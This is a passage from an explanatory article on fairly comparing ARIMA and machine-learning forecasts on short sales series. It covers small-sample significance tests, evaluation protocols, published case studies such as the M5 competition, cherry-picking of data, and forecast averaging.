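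Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero and always calling the difference significant. For eight forecasts six steps ahead, that rule gave a false-alarm rate of 47% in a test meant to have 10%. Harvey and colleagues recommend the version in Coroneo and Iacone's *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (2020), which keeps the false-alarm rate close to its target even with few forecasts. It estimates the variance from the slowest few cycles in the differences. Each cycle contributes a squared amount, so the estimate can't be negative. For the shop's twelve differences, it uses two cycles and gives a variance of 1.8 and a statistic of 2.07. The threshold is 2.78, so the gap still isn't significant.

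All these tests compare average accuracy, so they don't show whether ARIMA is better in ordinary months and the forest is better in hot ones. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu showed that the standard test also has less power when the accuracy gap between the models changes over time, because the changes inflate the variance estimate.

### A protocol for one short series

A sound test design can't make twelve months as informative as 57, but it can prevent an unfair comparison.

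The owner should use rolling-origin evaluation and keep all earlier months in the training data, rather than use a fixed-length window that drops the oldest month each time. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, most practitioners prefer to keep all the data when series are short. Hewamalage and colleagues note that software normally refits ARIMA at each forecast date, whereas machine-learning users tend to feed in new data and refit only occasionally. A forest takes seconds to fit to 48 rows, so the owner should refit both models at each forecast date.

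Tuning has to use only data from the training window. At the end of month 48, the owner could choose the forest's settings by their accuracy on months 37 to 48, then refit to all 48 months and forecast month 49. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) is a good example on a larger scale. The study reserves 180 days before the test period for tuning, then forecasts demand for 38 houses from 48 dates a week apart. Its code checks that every model has forecast the same houses, dates and horizons before it computes any score. Without that check, a model that failed to produce forecasts for a few difficult months could appear more accurate.

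Both models need the same information in a form they can use. If the forest gets a column for "degrees above 20", ARIMA should get it too. If ARIMA differences the series, the forest should also get a transformed target. Both should get the temperature forecasts that were available when each prediction was made, not the temperatures recorded later.

The owner should add the naive forecast, the seasonal naive forecast and exponential smoothing as benchmarks. If exponential smoothing beats both ARIMA and the forest, the difference between them hardly matters. A chart of forecasts against sales can't replace these benchmarks. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a rolling naive forecast looks convincing on a chart because it is the sales line shifted by one month.

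It is best to choose the main error measure in advance, based on the consequences of a wrong forecast, and to report the others so that readers can see whether the models' ranking depends on the measure.

Adding related series does more than anything else to shorten the test. Suppose the shop sells 20 drinks, and for each one the forest's monthly loss exceeds ARIMA's by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the differences of any two drinks have a correlation of 0.2, the average over the 20 drinks has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the statistic reaches 2 after about 14 months instead of the 57 needed for one drink. The owner should average the differences within each month and test those averages. Treating 20 drinks over 12 months as 240 independent results would greatly overstate the evidence, because one hot month affects all the drinks.

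### ARIMAX against support vector regression in Indian retail

A published comparison shows how these checks work in practice. Dar, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Retail Sales in the Indian Market*, forecast weekly sales from spending on television, radio and online advertising. They had 200 weeks of data, trained four models on the first 160 and tested them on the last 40:

| Model | MAPE | RMSE | MAE |
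|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 11.56% | 16.60 | 14.20 |
| Support vector regression | 11.66% | 19.47 | 15.41 |
| Random forest | 13.99% | 21.70 | 17.74 |
| XGBoost | 15.21% | 27.73 | 21.14 |

ARIMAX had the lowest error on all three measures, but its lead over support vector regression was only a tenth of a percentage point in MAPE. Dar and colleagues compared the two models with the Diebold-Mariano test and got a statistic of −0.890, with a p-value of 0.3734 based on the normal distribution. The small-sample correction raises the p-value only slightly, to about 0.38. With the same average gap and variability, the test would need about 200 weeks to reach a statistic of −2.

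The test found no significant difference between the two models, so it can't confirm that ARIMAX is better. Nor can it establish that they are equally good, because 40 weeks are too few. The abstract nonetheless presents the test as confirmation that ARIMAX is reliable and competitive.

ARIMAX has a larger lead over the tree ensembles than over support vector regression, but Dar and colleagues didn't test whether that larger lead is significant. The random forest's RMSE is 31% higher than ARIMAX's, and XGBoost's is 67% higher. By Ashley's thresholds for 40 observations, both gaps would probably be significant. The 17% gap between ARIMAX and support vector regression would be significant only if the two models' errors were highly correlated.

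A significant gap could still come from the set-up. Dar and colleagues list only the three advertising columns as inputs for the machine-learning models, whereas ARIMAX also used the previous week's error. They describe searching carefully for the machine-learning settings, yet in their limitations they mention defaults and say that more tuning might have helped. They include no naive forecast and use only one split of the data.

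The test also used the actual advertising spending in each test week. A retailer that sets its budgets in advance would know these values, but the paper's forecast for the following year uses average past spending instead. Weekly sales had a standard deviation of 53, so most of ARIMAX's accuracy came from using each week's actual spending. The 11.56% therefore doesn't show how accurate the forecast for the following year is likely to be.

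The study is reasonable evidence that a linear model suited this series better than two tree ensembles in one 40-week period. It doesn't show that ARIMAX beats machine learning in general, or even that it beat every machine-learning model in the study.

### The M5 winners in other test periods

A comparison can have thousands of series and still depend on one test period. The M5 competition scored 42,840 series, but on a single period of 28 days. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, rebuilt the main kinds of winning model and scored them on five consecutive 28-day periods. Contestants could see their scores for period 4 while they worked, and period 5 decided the final ranking. These are the scores across all levels of the data, where lower is better:

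| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (final) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on products, recursive | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.658 | 0.477 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Boosted trees on products, direct | 0.680 | 0.683 | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| Boosted trees on department totals | 0.534 | 0.631 | 0.509 | 0.576 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| M5 winner's average of six models | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.634 | 0.518 | 0.584 |

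On total sales, among the five models that Ma and Fildes built themselves, the recursive trees came first in period 4 and last in period 5, and the direct trees did the opposite. The trees fitted to department totals came first in neither period, but they had the lowest average over all five periods.

Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". The fourth-placed team had scored poorly in earlier periods with a similar direct method, and its high place surprised them.

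For individual products, the boosted trees beat both lasso models in all five periods, and the recursive version always beat the direct one. The ranking became unstable when the forecasts were added up, because errors for different products sometimes move together. In the earlier example of 10,000 products, unrelated errors of about 2 units each left the total off by about 200 units. A correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of errors would raise that to about 2,000. Training on individual products ignores these correlations, and Ma and Fildes found that they changed from one period to the next.

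One recommendation is that future competitions use several test periods. Someone forecasting a single series should be even more careful, because a three-month test covers only one season of one year.

### Untuned rivals and favourable data

Researchers who want to promote a new method can also bias a comparison without making an arithmetic mistake. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, warns that they may choose measures, rival methods or test data that exaggerate the method's benefits.

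Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how the choice of data affects the ranking of forecasting methods. They ranked 13 methods by sMAPE on 13 collections of series, and then on subsets of those collections. By choosing four collections, which they say is a typical number in published studies, a researcher could make any one of six methods (46%) look the best, or any one of ten (77%) look like one of the top three. Using six collections instead of three lowered the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. The ranks of classical methods such as ARIMA depended less on the choice of collections than those of recent neural networks.

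Researchers can favour their preferred method by setting up the other one poorly. An author who prefers ARIMA can fit a random forest with default settings to the raw levels of a growing series. An author who prefers machine learning can use a non-seasonal ARIMA model on seasonal data, or the same fixed orders for every series. Hewamalage and colleagues say they regularly see papers at leading AI conferences with inadequate benchmarks of this kind.

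Reporting the best of many versions of one model has a similar effect. Suppose the owner tries ten versions of the forest that are equally accurate in the long run. Over twelve months, chance shifts each version's average loss by about $3/\sqrt{12} = 0.87$ crates. If the shifts are independent, the best of the ten will look about 1.3 crates better than it is, which is more than the gap between ARIMA and the forest. Real versions have similar errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear. Choosing the start of the test period after seeing the results is the same kind of mistake.

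Out-of-sample tests offer some protection against false wins from trying many versions of a model. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) explain that a simple model has the advantage on new data unless the larger one is truly better, so a researcher has to try far more versions to produce a false win on new data than on the data used for fitting.

### Averaging the two models

When a test can't distinguish between two models, the forecaster can average their forecasts instead of choosing one. The absolute error of the averaged forecast is never larger than the average of the two models' absolute errors, and it is smaller when one forecast is too high and the other too low.

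Suppose ARIMA's RMSE is 10 crates, the forest's is 11, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. The mean squared error of the simple average is

$$\frac{10^2 + 11^2 + 2 \times 0.7 \times 10 \times 11}{4} = 93.75$$

so its RMSE is 9.7, lower than that of either model. We can also calculate the best possible weights. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the two models, the best weight on the second one is

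$$\delta = \frac{E(e_1^2) - E(e_1 e_2)}{E(e_1^2) + E(e_2^2) - 2E(e_1 e_2)}$$

which gives the forest a weight of $23/67 = 0.34$ and the combination an RMSE of 9.6. The gain over equal weights is less than 0.1 crates. With only twelve test months, the estimate of this weight would have a standard error of about 0.34, as large as the weight itself, so equal weights are the safer choice.

The same formula gives another test, which suits the owner's problem better than asking which model is more accurate. If $\delta$ is zero, the forest adds nothing to ARIMA, and forecasters say ARIMA *encompasses* it. The owner can test this with the corrected Diebold-Mariano statistic by setting $d_t = e_{1t}(e_{1t} - e_{2t})$, although Harvey and colleagues found that this test also needs large differences or long test periods.

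Ma and Fildes's results support averaging as protection against a bad period. The M5 winner's equal-weight average of six models beat all six in two of the five periods. In the other three it scored between the best and the worst of them, and overall its scores varied less from period to period.

Averaging the two forecasts doesn't help if one model is much worse. With a correlation of 0.7 between the errors, the simple average beats ARIMA only if the forest's RMSE is less than 17% higher than ARIMA's. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 5%. A forest fitted to the untransformed levels of a growing series will usually exceed that limit, so it's better to fix the forest before averaging.
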